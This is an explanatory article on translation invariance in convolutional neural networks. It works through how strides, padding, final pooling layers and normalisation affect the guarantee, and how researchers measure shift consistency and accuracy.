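# Translation invariance in convolutional neural networks: what is built in, what must be learned, and how to test it

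## Invariance, equivariance and the parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that learns from examples to classify images, sounds and other data arranged on a grid. CNNs were the default tool of computer vision for years and are still widely used alongside newer designs such as the transformer. A translation, or shift, moves the content of an image sideways or up and down without otherwise changing it. A network is translation-invariant if its output stays the same after such a move. For example, it labels a cat as "cat" whether the cat is in the top left corner or the bottom right.

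Most CNNs are not translation invariant by design, though many become so through training on suitable images. Researchers have often described the invariance as built in. Looking at the parts of a network makes this confusion easier to clear up.

### From pixels to an answer

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A neural network turns that grid into an answer through a series of simple calculations called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the products. The weights start out more or less random. The training procedure feeds in labelled images, compares the network's output with the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

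*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes LeNet-5, a network for reading handwritten digits that is small enough to follow from input to output. The input is an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The first layer has six filters, each a 5 by 5 square of weights. To apply a filter, the network places it over the top left corner of the image, multiplies its 25 weights by the 25 pixels underneath, adds up the products and one more weight (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed S-shaped function. The result is a number that is large where the pixels resemble the pattern in the filter, such as a short vertical stroke, and small where they don't. The network then moves the filter across the image one pixel at a time, row by row, and repeats the calculation at each position. The grid of results is called a feature map.

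In the first layer of LeNet-5, a filter five pixels wide fits into a row of 32 pixels at 28 positions, so each of the six feature maps has 28 by 28 entries. Each map uses the same 26 parameters (25 weights and a bias) at all 784 positions. The layer therefore has 122,304 connections but only 156 parameters to learn. This weight sharing is what people mean when they say that CNNs handle translation.

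The filter can also move in larger steps, and the step size is called the stride. A stride of two keeps only every second position of the feature map in each direction. Designers can add padding, a frame of extra pixels (usually zeros) around the image, so that the filter can be centred on the border pixels. For an input *n* pixels wide, a filter *k* wide, *p* pixels of padding on each side and a stride of *s*, the feature map is (*n* − *k* + 2*p*)/*s* + 1 entries wide, rounded down. LeNet-5 uses no padding and a stride of one in its first layer, so the feature maps there are 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 entries wide.

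The next step, pooling, condenses small neighbourhoods of a feature map. LeNet-5 reduces each 2 by 2 block to one number based on the block's average, so a 28 by 28 map becomes 14 by 14. Many later networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of the four numbers. LeCun et al. reasoned that once a filter has detected a feature, the feature's exact position matters little and can even be harmful, because the strokes of a seven fall in slightly different places each time someone writes one. A second round of filters and pooling leaves LeNet-5 with sixteen 5 by 5 maps.

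Those sixteen maps hold 400 numbers, which LeNet-5 feeds into what is effectively a fully connected layer of 120 units. Each unit has a separate weight for each number. A stroke in the top left of a map therefore reaches a unit through different weights than the same stroke in the bottom right, and nothing in the design makes those weights equal. Two more layers follow, one with 84 units and an output layer with ten, one for each digit.

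The common alternative is global average pooling (GAP), which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. Sixteen maps would then yield sixteen numbers instead of 400. These numbers measure how strongly each feature is present in the whole image, but not where it is. VGG16, a widely used network from 2014, ends in fully connected layers, while the equally common ResNet-50 uses GAP.

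### The two definitions, on eight numbers

Write *x* for an image, *T* for a shift, and *f* for a network or any part of one. Then *f* is translation-invariant if

*f*(*Tx*) = *f*(*x*)

and translation-equivariant if

*f*(*Tx*) = *T f*(*x*).

In words, an invariant function gives the same output after a shift of the input, while the output of an equivariant function shifts along with the input. (The second formula takes a small liberty. The *T* on the right acts on a feature map, which may be coarser than the image, so the output moves by a corresponding amount and not always by the same number of places.)

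A row of eight numbers can illustrate the difference. The input is all zeros except for the pattern 1 2, and the filter is (1, 2), applied with a stride of one and no padding.

| | Original | Shifted three places |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 |
| Feature map | 2 5 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 2 5 2 0 |
| Average of the map (GAP) | 9/7 | 9/7 |
| Weighted sum with weights 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 9 | 0 |

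The first three entries of the original feature map are 1×0 + 2×1 = 2, 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 and 1×2 + 2×0 = 2. The response peaks where the input matches the filter. After the shift, the same three responses appear three places further on, so the feature map is equivariant. It is not invariant, because the two maps differ in six of their seven entries.

Whether the final answer changes depends on the last stage. The average ignores the order of the numbers, so it is 9/7 both times. The weighted sum in the bottom row, which stands for a fully connected stage, falls from 9 to 0. A trained network can have the same problem. If the pattern appeared only on the left during training, the last four weights were multiplied by zero in every example, so their values never affected the error and training did not correct them. They are set to zero here for simplicity, but in a real network they would stay near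 their random starting values, which would work no better.

The example is a friendly one. Strides above one, and patterns that touch the border, can break both equalities.

Invariance alone does not make a network useful. A network that answers "cat" to every image satisfies the first formula. Some tasks also call for equivariance instead. To read a handwritten word, for example, a program must know which letter is where. *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, a 1995 handbook article by LeCun and Bengio, describes replicating a character recogniser across the whole word. Each output gives evidence about the character centred at its own position, and a second program uses these outputs to assemble the word. Averaging the outputs over positions would discard the information about where each letter is.

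### Architectural, trained and online invariance

Even with the formula settled, "this network is invariant" can mean several things, depending on where the invariance comes from and which objects it covers. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021) draws the distinctions that matter most in practice.

Architectural invariance follows from the structure of the network, whatever its weights or training data. For example, in the eight-number network with an average at the end, the two averages would still agree if the filter (1, 2) were replaced with any other two numbers. We can know this without training or running the network.

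Trained invariance means recognising a class at the locations where it appeared in training. If the training images show dogs all over the image area, the network can recognise a dog in a new photograph at any of those locations, because a fully connected stage has had the chance to set the relevant weights for each one. This is common because engineers routinely shift or crop training images at random to get more varied examples from them (data augmentation), which also puts the objects in many places.

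Online invariance is the more demanding ability to recognise a new object at other locations after learning it at only one. People can do this. To test a network, experimenters usually train it on objects at one location, such as ten handwritten digits always at the left edge of a black canvas, and then present the same digits elsewhere on the canvas. If the network still classifies them correctly, it has online invariance for those digits.

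A network with architectural invariance also has online invariance. Other networks can learn online invariance if earlier training on other objects shapes their weights in the right way. Biscione and Bowers warn against confusing this learned online invariance with "trained invariance", since it extends to objects that the network did not see at different positions during training.

The statement "this CNN is invariant to translation" can be true of VGG16 in one sense and false in another. It is true in the trained sense of a copy trained on digits scattered over the whole canvas until it classifies them well. It is false in the online sense of a fresh copy trained only on digits at the left edge. In *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Biscione and Bowers, 2020), such a copy was accurate at the trained location and nowhere else. The statement is also false of VGG16 in the architectural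 sense, because both copies have the same filters, strides and layers, and a structural guarantee would have held for the second copy too.

### Where the belief came from

The idea that such networks are unaffected by position is older than the name "convolutional network". *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) presented a model of pattern recognition based on the visual system of animals. Fukushima's earlier model, the cognitron, had treated one pattern at two positions as two different patterns. To correct this, the neocognitron arranged its feature-detecting cells in planes. All the cells in a plane had the same input weights but took their input from different positions. A second kind of cell responded whenever at least one detector in its neighbourhood responded strongly, so it kept responding when the pattern moved a little. In the last stage, each plane had one such cell, whose receptive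 field (the part of the input that can influence it) covered the entire image.

Fukushima reported that the response of this last stage was "not affected by the pattern's position at all", though he wrote "little affected" in the introduction to the same paper. The claim had a basis in the neocognitron's structure, because each plane in the last stage had a single cell that drew on the whole image, which is close to global pooling.

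The same goes for the time-delay neural network in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, 1989), which distinguished the spoken consonants B, D and G. Here the shift is in time, because a sound may start slightly earlier or later and software cannot always segment speech precisely beforehand. The input was 15 frames of 10 milliseconds each. The first layer applied the same weights to every three-frame window, and the second applied its own shared weights to every five-frame window of the first layer's output. The output unit for each consonant then summed the evidence over the nine remaining positions with equal weights. The network classified 98.5 percent of the test sounds correctly, compared with 93.7 percent for the best rival method the team tried, and it also worked on grossly misaligned examples.

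LeCun's networks kept the shared weights but dropped the sum over positions at the end. LeCun and Bengio still wrote in 1995 that shift invariance is "automatically obtained" by replicating weights across space, and LeCun et al. repeated the sentence in 1998. Both texts also describe equivariance correctly, saying that a shift of the input shifts the feature map and leaves it otherwise unchanged. Elsewhere, both are more careful about invariance. LeCun et al. wrote of "some degree" of invariance and fed LeNet-5 characters that were already roughly centred, while LeCun and Bengio conceded that "fully invariant recognition is still beyond reach".

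Later authors tended to repeat the bold sentence without its caveats. In *Deep Learning*, an essay otherwise sceptical of the technology, Marcus (2018) states that convolution makes networks "innately capture a property known as translational invariance", so that a circle in the top left counts as the same as one in the bottom right even without direct experience. He is in effect claiming that the architecture provides online invariance. In support, he quotes a remark by Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, that the ability to deal with translation is built into CNNs, but a bracketed insertion in his quotation changes "translation" to "translational invariance". Their paper describes CNNs as using "translated replicas of learned feature detectors", which is a fair account of why feature maps are equivariant.

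Biscione and Bowers attribute the belief to two misunderstandings. The first is this confusion of equivariance with invariance, and the second is a failure to distinguish trained from online invariance. A footnote in Marcus happens to illustrate the second. AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made CNNs famous, was trained with each image shown at many locations. If it recognised objects all over the image, either its training data or convolution could explain why.

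Anyone who has to vouch for a particular network therefore has three tasks. The first is to work out from the architecture, especially its strides, padding and final stage, which properties hold for any weights. The second is to teach the network any invariance the architecture doesn't guarantee, by choosing which objects appear at which locations in the training data, and to watch for later training that might undo it. The third is to test the finished network by moving the relevant objects to the relevant locations and comparing the outputs.

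## What the architecture guarantees, layer by layer

A network's design guarantees equivariance up to a given layer if, for that layer and every layer before it, shifting the input simply shifts the output, whatever the weights. If this holds for every layer before a final step that ignores position, such as global average pooling (GAP), the whole network is invariant. In ordinary networks, strides above one, fully connected layers, image borders and a few kinds of normalisation layer can break equivariance.

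### The ideal case

Take a row of *n* pixels and a filter with a stride of one. Treat the row as a ring, so that a filter running off the right end continues at the left (circular padding). The entry of the feature map at position *i* is

*y*[*i*] = Σ *w*[*j*] *x*[*i* + *j*],

where the sum runs over the filter's weights *w*[*j*]. Now shift the input by *t* places, so that the new input is *x*′[*i*] = *x*[*i* − *t*]. On a ring this is a circular shift: pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. The new feature map is

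*y*′[*i*] = Σ *w*[*j*] *x*′[*i* + *j*] = Σ *w*[*j*] *x*[*i* − *t* + *j*] = *y*[*i* − *t*],

which is the old feature map shifted by *t* places. The values of the weights play no part in this. All the derivation needs is weight sharing: the same *w*[*j*] applies at every position *i*. A second dimension adds a second index, and extra input maps only add terms to the sum.

The layers in between also preserve translation equivariance. A bias adds the same number everywhere. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, treats each entry separately. Max pooling with a stride of one takes the largest number in each window, and the windows' contents move with the input. GAP's output does not depend on the order of the entries, so any fully connected layers after it receive the same numbers before and after a shift.

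*Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) gives this derivation in two dimensions for physics simulations, where the borders are circular. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, reached the same conclusion for images, ignoring borders, and tested it. They trained a small network without any subsampling on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. It was about 80 percent accurate, similar to a counterpart with subsampling. When they shrank the test pictures and placed them on a black background, moving the pictures by one pixel did not change the network's predictions, even though it had never been trained on pictures of that size.

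The belief that convolution brings invariance has a sound basis, and textbooks still teach it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) proposes an exercise in which a network learns to distinguish plus signs from circles near the centre of a 16 by 16 image and then has to classify them near the corners. The network ends in a global max pool, which keeps only the largest entry of each feature map and ignores position just as GAP does. But the same chapter describes a real CNN as alternating convolution and pooling, and the derivation first fails at the pooling steps because each one roughly halves the width and height.

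### Strides

The usual max-pooling layer has a window and stride of two. The table splits it into pooling at every position and then keeping every second result.

| | Original | Shifted one place | Shifted two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 3 3 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 3 3 0 0 |
| Max pooling, stride 1 | 0 3 3 3 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 3 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 3 3 3 0 0 |
| Every second entry | 0 3 0 0 | 0 3 3 0 | 0 0 3 0 |
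| Sum | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A shift of one place doubles the sum from 3 to 6, and therefore doubles the GAP average from 0.75 to 1.5. This happens because the layer discards every second entry, so it keeps either one or two of the three 3s, depending on where the run begins. Pooling itself doesn't cause the change, since the second row moves with the input. For other inputs, the two outputs can have no values in common. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) uses the signal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which pools to 1, 3, 5, but to 2, 4, 6 after a shift of one place.

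A shift of two places restores the sum, and the derivation above shows why. With a stride of *s*, the filter visits only every *s*-th position:

*y*[*i*] = Σ *w*[*j*] *x*[*si* + *j*].

After a shift of the input by *t* places, this becomes

*y*′[*i*] = Σ *w*[*j*] *x*[*si* − *t* + *j*] = Σ *w*[*j*] *x*[*s*(*i* − *t*/*s*) + *j*].

If *t* is a multiple of *s*, the right-hand side is *y*[*i* − *t*/*s*], so the feature map shifts by a whole number of places. Otherwise *i* − *t*/*s* is not an integer. The filter then covers groups of pixels that it skipped before the shift, so the old feature map does not contain the new outputs.

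Strides multiply along the network. If the first strided layer has a stride of *s*₁, it turns a shift of *t* pixels into a shift of *t*/*s*₁ places, which must be a multiple of the next stride, *s*₂. The input shift must therefore be a multiple of *s*₁*s*₂, and so on through all the layers. A network that halves its maps five times has a total stride of 32. Since this applies both horizontally and vertically, its guarantee covers only one in 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, at 60, so its guarantee covers only one shift in 3,600.

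Measurements show the same pattern. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) gave a simple digit classifier a global average pooling layer and shifted the digits step by step. Accuracy rose and fell periodically, peaking at multiples of the pooling window size for windows of two, three and four pixels.

### When a strided network is invariant anyway

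A shift that the architecture doesn't cover may or may not change the answer, and Azulay and Weiss used the sampling theorem from signal processing to work out when it does. According to the theorem, a signal can be completely reconstructed from its samples if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. If the signal contains frequencies above half the sampling rate, the samples misrepresent it, which is called aliasing.

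Apply this to a feature map *r* of which a strided layer keeps only the positions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. If the map is smooth enough, every discarded value is a weighted sum of the ones kept:

*r*(*x*) = Σ *B*(*x* − *x*ᵢ) *r*(*x*ᵢ),

where *B* is a fixed interpolation function. Azulay and Weiss call such a map "shiftable", a term they took from a 1992 paper by Simoncelli and colleagues. Now add up both sides over all positions *x*. The left side becomes the sum of the full map, which a shift doesn't change. On the right, each kept value *r*(*x*ᵢ) is multiplied by the same constant, the sum of *B* over all positions. The sum of the kept values is therefore a fixed fraction of the full sum, and it doesn't change either. The individual values differ after the shift, but GAP gives the same result.

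So with strides and global average pooling, invariance depends on how smooth the feature maps are. Suppose a filter responds to a dog's eye only when the eye is exactly at the centre of its window. Its map has a single spike, which a stride of two keeps if the eye is on an even pixel and discards if it is on an odd one. A filter that also responds when the eye is slightly off centre produces a broad bump, and the stride keeps enough of it in both cases for the average to stay about the same.

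The obvious remedy is to blur each map before subsampling it. Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show why this gives no guarantee. A simpler one with the same outcome is:

| | Spike at position 4 | Spike at position 5 | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Blurred with 1 2 1 | 0 0 1 2 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 0 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Every second entry | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 2 0 | 2 and 2 |
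| ReLU after subtracting 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 and 1 |

The blur removes sharp detail, but the ReLU then zeroes every value that does not exceed the threshold. This can create new sharp detail after the layer has already discarded half the positions. Whether it does depends on the learned weights and biases, so nobody can rule it out from the architecture alone.

Azulay and Weiss also tested where trained networks lose shift invariance. They attached new classifiers to the intermediate layers of three well-known networks and shifted the input by one pixel. With classifiers on early layers, the top answer changed less than 5 percent of the time, and the rate rose with depth. This is consistent with the harm from subsampling accumulating across layers, but the number of ReLUs also grows with depth, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

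### Fully connected final layers

Suppose that the last feature map *y* feeds directly into a fully connected unit with the weights *v*[*i*]. Its output is Σ *v*[*i*] *y*[*i*]. If the map shifts by *t* places on the ring, the output becomes

Σ *v*[*i*] *y*[*i* − *t*] = Σ *v*[*i* + *t*] *y*[*i*].

For this to equal the original output for every possible map, *v*[*i* + *t*] must equal *v*[*i*] at every position. For a shift of one place, this means all the weights must be equal, so the only fully connected unit that guarantees invariance is one that computes the average, as GAP does, times a constant. A fully connected layer therefore doesn't generally guarantee invariance, even to a shift by a multiple of the total stride, which moves the last feature map by a whole number of places.

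Parameter counts show how many weights would have to agree. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues adapted VGG16 to 160 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. A fully connected final layer needed 5,243,040 parameters, while GAP followed by a fully connected layer needed only 82,080. The numbers fit a last stage of 512 feature maps with 8 by 8 positions each:

8 × 8 × 512 × 160 + 160 = 5,243,040

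512 × 160 + 160 = 82,080

(The extra 160 are the biases.) The first version has 64 weights for each combination of feature map and class, one per position, and only training can make them match. The second uses a single weight per combination at all positions.

### Borders

Everything so far assumed circular borders, but photographs have edges, and most networks pad them with zeros. The padding makes the edge detectable. Take a row of seven identical pixels with the value 1, and a filter that adds up each pixel and its two neighbours:

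| | Zero padding | Circular padding |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| After one layer | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 |
| After two layers | 5 8 9 9 9 8 5 | 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 |
| After three layers | 13 22 26 27 26 22 13 | 27 27 27 27 27 27 27 |

The input contains no information about position, but after three layers with zero padding, each value indicates its distance from the nearest edge. Each further layer extends this effect farther into the image. A black background gives only limited protection. It matches the first layer's padding, but a positive bias in that layer turns the black area into a non-zero constant, which differs from the zeros around the next layer's input.

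A feature map can also lose a response at its border. For example, a filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour shifts the image one place to the left. If a row is all zeros except for one pixel of value 1, and the convolution uses zero padding, that pixel stays in the feature map when it starts at the right end of the row but is lost when it starts at the left end. The map's maximum is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the output of global max pooling still depends on position, which pooling is supposed to discard.

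Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, demonstrated this with a single-layer network that had one 5 by 5 filter, zero padding, a ReLU and a global max pool. They trained it to tell whether a picture was in the top left or the bottom right of a larger image. The picture was the same in both cases, so an invariant network could only have guessed, but this one learned to answer perfectly.

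They then tested whether a network would pick up location when the task didn't call for it. Each image showed a red and a green block on a black background. In one class red was to the left of green, and in the other green was to the left of red. In the training images, the first class always appeared near the top and the second near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a four-layer network with a global max pool ten times for each way of handling borders. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

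| Borders | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular padding | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full padding | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Full padding adds enough zeros for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, so no response is lost at the border. With no padding or ordinary zero padding, the networks had learned "top" and "bottom" instead of the order of the colours, and they got almost everything wrong when the arrangement changed. With circular or full padding, location made no difference to average accuracy. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute the lower score of circular padding to the artificial content it creates by joining opposite edges of the image. The equal averages show that the networks no longer used location as a shortcut, but because the networks also contained strides, they don't prove that every image got the same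 answer at both heights.

Removing the padding made things worse because, without it, a filter three pixels wide covers the outermost pixel of a row in only one position, compared with two under zero padding and three in the middle of the row. Responses near the edge therefore disappear even more easily. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) states in its abstract that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding". The result here conflicts with that claim, which is too strong as a general statement.

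An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers points the same way. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, took networks already trained on ImageNet, froze their weights, and trained one small extra layer to turn their feature maps into a picture that brightens steadily from one side to the other. The input photograph is no help with this, so the extra layer can succeed only if the feature maps contain information about position. The correlation between its output and the correct picture was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, but only 0.01 when the extra layer worked directly on the photograph. Even when the input was entirely black, the figures for the two networks were 0.75 and 0.99. In VGG16 the information grew with depth, from 0.10 in the first block of layers to 0.66 in the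 fifth. When the team removed all padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Padding was evidently a major source of the position information, though a good deal remained. (The network had been trained with padding, so removing it afterwards also disturbed its features in other ways.)

The effect reaches far from the edge. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the top-left or bottom-right task with ImageNet photographs, surrounding the scene with wider and wider black borders. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, could still learn to tell the locations apart with a border of 128 pixels, which is more than the 112 pixels that separate the center of a standard 224 by 224 image from its nearest edge. BagNet-33, whose units each draw on only 33 by 33 pixels of the image, failed once the edge was too far away.

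GAP does not remove such information once it is in the feature maps. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs in one cell of a grid and trained a ResNet-18 ending in GAP to name the cell. The network was 100 percent accurate on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells. It can do this by giving each cell its own feature map, with high values only when the photograph is in that cell. Averaging discards the position within each map, but the map with the high average still identifies the cell. Padding with copies or mirror images of the border pixels instead of zeros did not change the result.

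In most of these experiments, the researchers trained a network or an extra layer specifically to find positions. That is enough to refute an architectural guarantee, which has to hold for all weights, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on position. Position information can also be useful. Kayhan and van Gemert note that skies tend to be at the top of photographs and sofas at the bottom, and that a network should use location where it really helps to distinguish the classes.

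Real shifts are also rarely circular. When a camera moves, or a program crops a slightly different section of a larger photograph, new scene content enters on one side (a crop shift). Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, point out that the small differences at the edge grow and spread from layer to layer, until invariance is lost even without subsampling. No design can prevent this in general, because the two inputs contain different content, in the extreme case another object.

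*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) gives an idea of the size of border effects. It tested a network with two convolutional layers, a stride of one, zero padding and GAP. The test shifted 100 CIFAR-10 photographs by one pixel in each of eight directions and filled the vacated edge with zeros. The prediction stayed the same in 85 percent of cases. Since no layer had a stride above one, the remaining explanations for the other 15 percent are the padding and the strip of the picture that each shift cut off. The failures were concentrated among the diagonal shifts, which affect two edges. The network had only brief training, so many of its predictions may have been close enough to the decision boundary for a small change to alter them.

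### Normalisation layers

Most modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which make training more stable by keeping activations within a convenient range. These layers subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale and add a learned offset. They differ in which activations share a mean and standard deviation, and in which share a scale and offset.

Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved which normalization layers are translation-equivariant. A layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts if its learned scale and offset are the same at every position. If they vary, equivariance fails because the weights stay in place when the content moves, as in a fully connected layer. The means and standard deviations don't break equivariance, because they either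 move with the content or are the same everywhere.

Shifts by a fraction of a pixel are harder to handle, and they matter in practice because an object in front of a camera seldom moves by a whole number of pixels. For these shifts, the standard deviation in a normalization layer must also cover all positions of a feature map. If the layer calculates a separate standard deviation for each position, it divides one varying signal by another. The result can contain finer detail than the grid can represent, which causes aliasing.

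To test this, Scanvic and colleagues took feature maps that ResNet-18 produced from 50,000 ImageNet photographs and passed them through each kind of layer, once shifting the maps before the layer and once after it. The errors below measure the difference between the two results.

| Layer | Mean and standard deviation taken over | Learned scale varies with position | Error, whole pixels | Error, any distance |
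|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | all positions, all images in the batch | no | 0.000000009 | 0.000001 |
| InstanceNorm | all positions | no learned scale | 0.00000001 | 0.000007 |
| LayerNorm across feature maps | one position, all feature maps | no | 0.000000005 | 0.002 |
| LayerNorm across everything | all positions, all feature maps | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tiny errors are consistent with rounding. BatchNorm, the most common type in CNNs, passes both tests. The third type, used in the modern CNN design ConvNeXt, passes only for shifts by whole pixels. The last type fails completely, but its exact error is a poor guide to trained networks because the test used partly random numbers for the learned scales.

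ReLU is equivariant only for whole-pixel shifts, because the sharp corners it creates in a signal contain arbitrarily fine detail. A network with ordinary ReLUs therefore has no exact guarantee of equivariance for half-pixel shifts, whichever normalisation it uses.

### Networks that do have the guarantee

Weight sharing builds translation equivariance into a CNN, so a filter that has learned to detect an eye in one place will detect it elsewhere without further training. A CNN can also be exactly invariant to translation and still be useful.

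The simplest way is to avoid subsampling, as Azulay and Weiss did for CIFAR-10, but this takes a lot of memory and computing time for larger images. Chaman and Dokmanić found a way to keep the strides. A stride of two can keep either the even or the odd positions of a row, and a shift by one place swaps the two sets. Standard networks always keep the same positions, while Chaman and Dokmanić's layer keeps the set with the larger sum of squares.

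In the max-pooling example above, pooling with a stride of one gave 0 3 3 3 0 0 0 0. The candidates are 0 3 0 0 and 3 3 0 0, and the layer keeps the second. After the shift by one place, the candidates are 0 3 3 0 and 0 3 0 0, and the layer keeps the first. The kept values sum to 6 both times. With circular padding and GAP, networks built this way gave the same classification after every circular shift tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even before training. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) later replaced the fixed rule with a learned one and kept the guarantee.

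A network can fit difficult training data even under such a strict constraint. In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) showed how to construct a network from equivariant convolutions and a global max pool that classifies every training image correctly, provided no image is a shifted copy of one in another class. The method worked on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, though for CIFAR-10 they used a stride of two, which made the network invariant only to shifts by multiples of two pixels. The result doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new images.

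### The checklist, applied to VGG16 and ResNet-50

The table applies these checks to two widely used networks in their standard form, with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Check | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all the strides | 32 (five max-pooling layers with a stride of two) | 32 (one max-pooling layer and four strided convolution stages) |
| Look at the padding | Zeros | Zeros |
| Look for learned scales that vary with position | None (no normalisation; a common variant, VGG16bn, uses BatchNorm) | None (BatchNorm) |
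| See what receives the last feature maps | A fully connected layer, with a separate weight for each of 7 × 7 positions | GAP |
| Invariance guaranteed for any weights | None | None |
| The same with circular padding | None | Circular shifts by multiples of 32 pixels |

VGG16 ends in fully connected layers, which don't guarantee translation invariance, so changing its padding alone would not produce a guarantee. Replacing those layers with global average pooling would put VGG16 in the same position as ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has a suitable final stage, but its zero padding rules out an exact guarantee even for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. With circular padding, ResNet-50 would be guaranteed exact invariance to 7 × 7 = 49 of the 50,176 possible circular shifts, including the shift by zero.

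Two networks with the same entries in this table can still behave very differently. Biscione and Bowers tested VGG16 and ResNet-50 without pretraining. VGG16, to which they had added GAP, recognised about 98 percent of objects at new locations, while ResNet-50, which already includes GAP, did poorly. They couldn't explain the difference, but noted that ResNet-50's accuracy varied across the image in a checkerboard pattern, which researchers usually attribute to strides.

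The smoothness of the feature maps may be the reason. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, the last feature maps of a trained VGG16 were blurred, and their sum stayed roughly constant as the object moved. The last feature maps of two more modern networks were sharper and sometimes lost the response altogether. This difference may come partly from how the networks subsample. VGG16 takes the maximum of each 2 by 2 block, so every position can affect the output. Some of ResNet-50's connections use 1 by 1 filters with a stride of two, which skip three out of four positions.

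## Measuring invariance, and how networks trained at one location score

An ordinary CNN has almost no guaranteed invariance, so the only way to find out how it handles shifts is to move objects around in the image and compare the results. Researchers have measured how often the network is right, how often its answer changes, and how much its internal activations change. The same network can score very well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

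### Comparing answers

The most direct test places every object at many positions and records the accuracy at each. Biscione and Bowers used a grid of 19 by 19 positions spread evenly over the image and plotted the results as a heatmap. The heatmap shows how accuracy varies with position, which a single average does not. A network that recognises every object in the left half of the image and none in the right half averages 50 percent, as does one that recognises half the objects at every position.

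A map can still mislead if its positions are too far apart. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 19 by 19 grid has a position roughly every ten to twelve pixels, but errors caused by a stride of two can appear or disappear with a shift of one pixel. If the spacing is a multiple of the network's total stride, the test includes only shifts for which striding causes little error.

Accuracy also mixes invariance with general classification ability. To separate them, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues subtracted the accuracy at each position from the accuracy at the centre. They tested several versions of VGG16 on ImageNet photographs shifted by up to 50 pixels. The version with the highest average accuracy, 67 percent, lost 9 percentage points on average relative to the centre. Another version was more invariant, losing only 5 points, although its average accuracy was lower, at 63.6 percent.

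Accuracy can stay constant even when a network's answers change. Suppose a network recognises the first three of four images when the objects are on the left, and the last three when they are on the right. Its accuracy is 75 percent both times, but its answers for the first and fourth images have changed.

Consistency detects such changes. It is the chance that a random shift leaves the output the same. Adversarial robustness is stricter and asks whether any allowed shift changes the output. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, write the two measures in a form equivalent to this:

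consistency = average over images *x* and shifts *T* of [*f*(*Tx*) = *f*(*x*)]

adversarial robustness = average over images *x* of the minimum over shifts *T* of [*f*(*Tx*) = *f*(*x*)]

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false, so the minimum is 0 if any shift changes the answer.

Consistency and adversarial robustness can differ widely. Suppose the test allows the eight one-pixel shifts (sideways, up, down and diagonally), and the network's label for each image changes under exactly one of them. Consistency is then 7/8, or 87.5 percent, while adversarial robustness is zero. Allowing more shifts can lower adversarial robustness but never raise it, so a robustness figure means little without the list of allowed shifts.

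Neither measure depends on whether the answers are correct, so both belong next to an accuracy figure. Both also depend on what counts as the output. Shifman and Weiss first used the label. In a second version, they took the network's internal description of the image and searched 1,300 images of the same class for the one with the most similar description. The output counts as unchanged if the search finds the same image before and after the shift. With labels, ResNet-50 scored 94.5 percent on consistency and 86.5 percent on adversarial robustness for one-pixel shifts. With the image search, it scored 76.0 and 46.3 percent.

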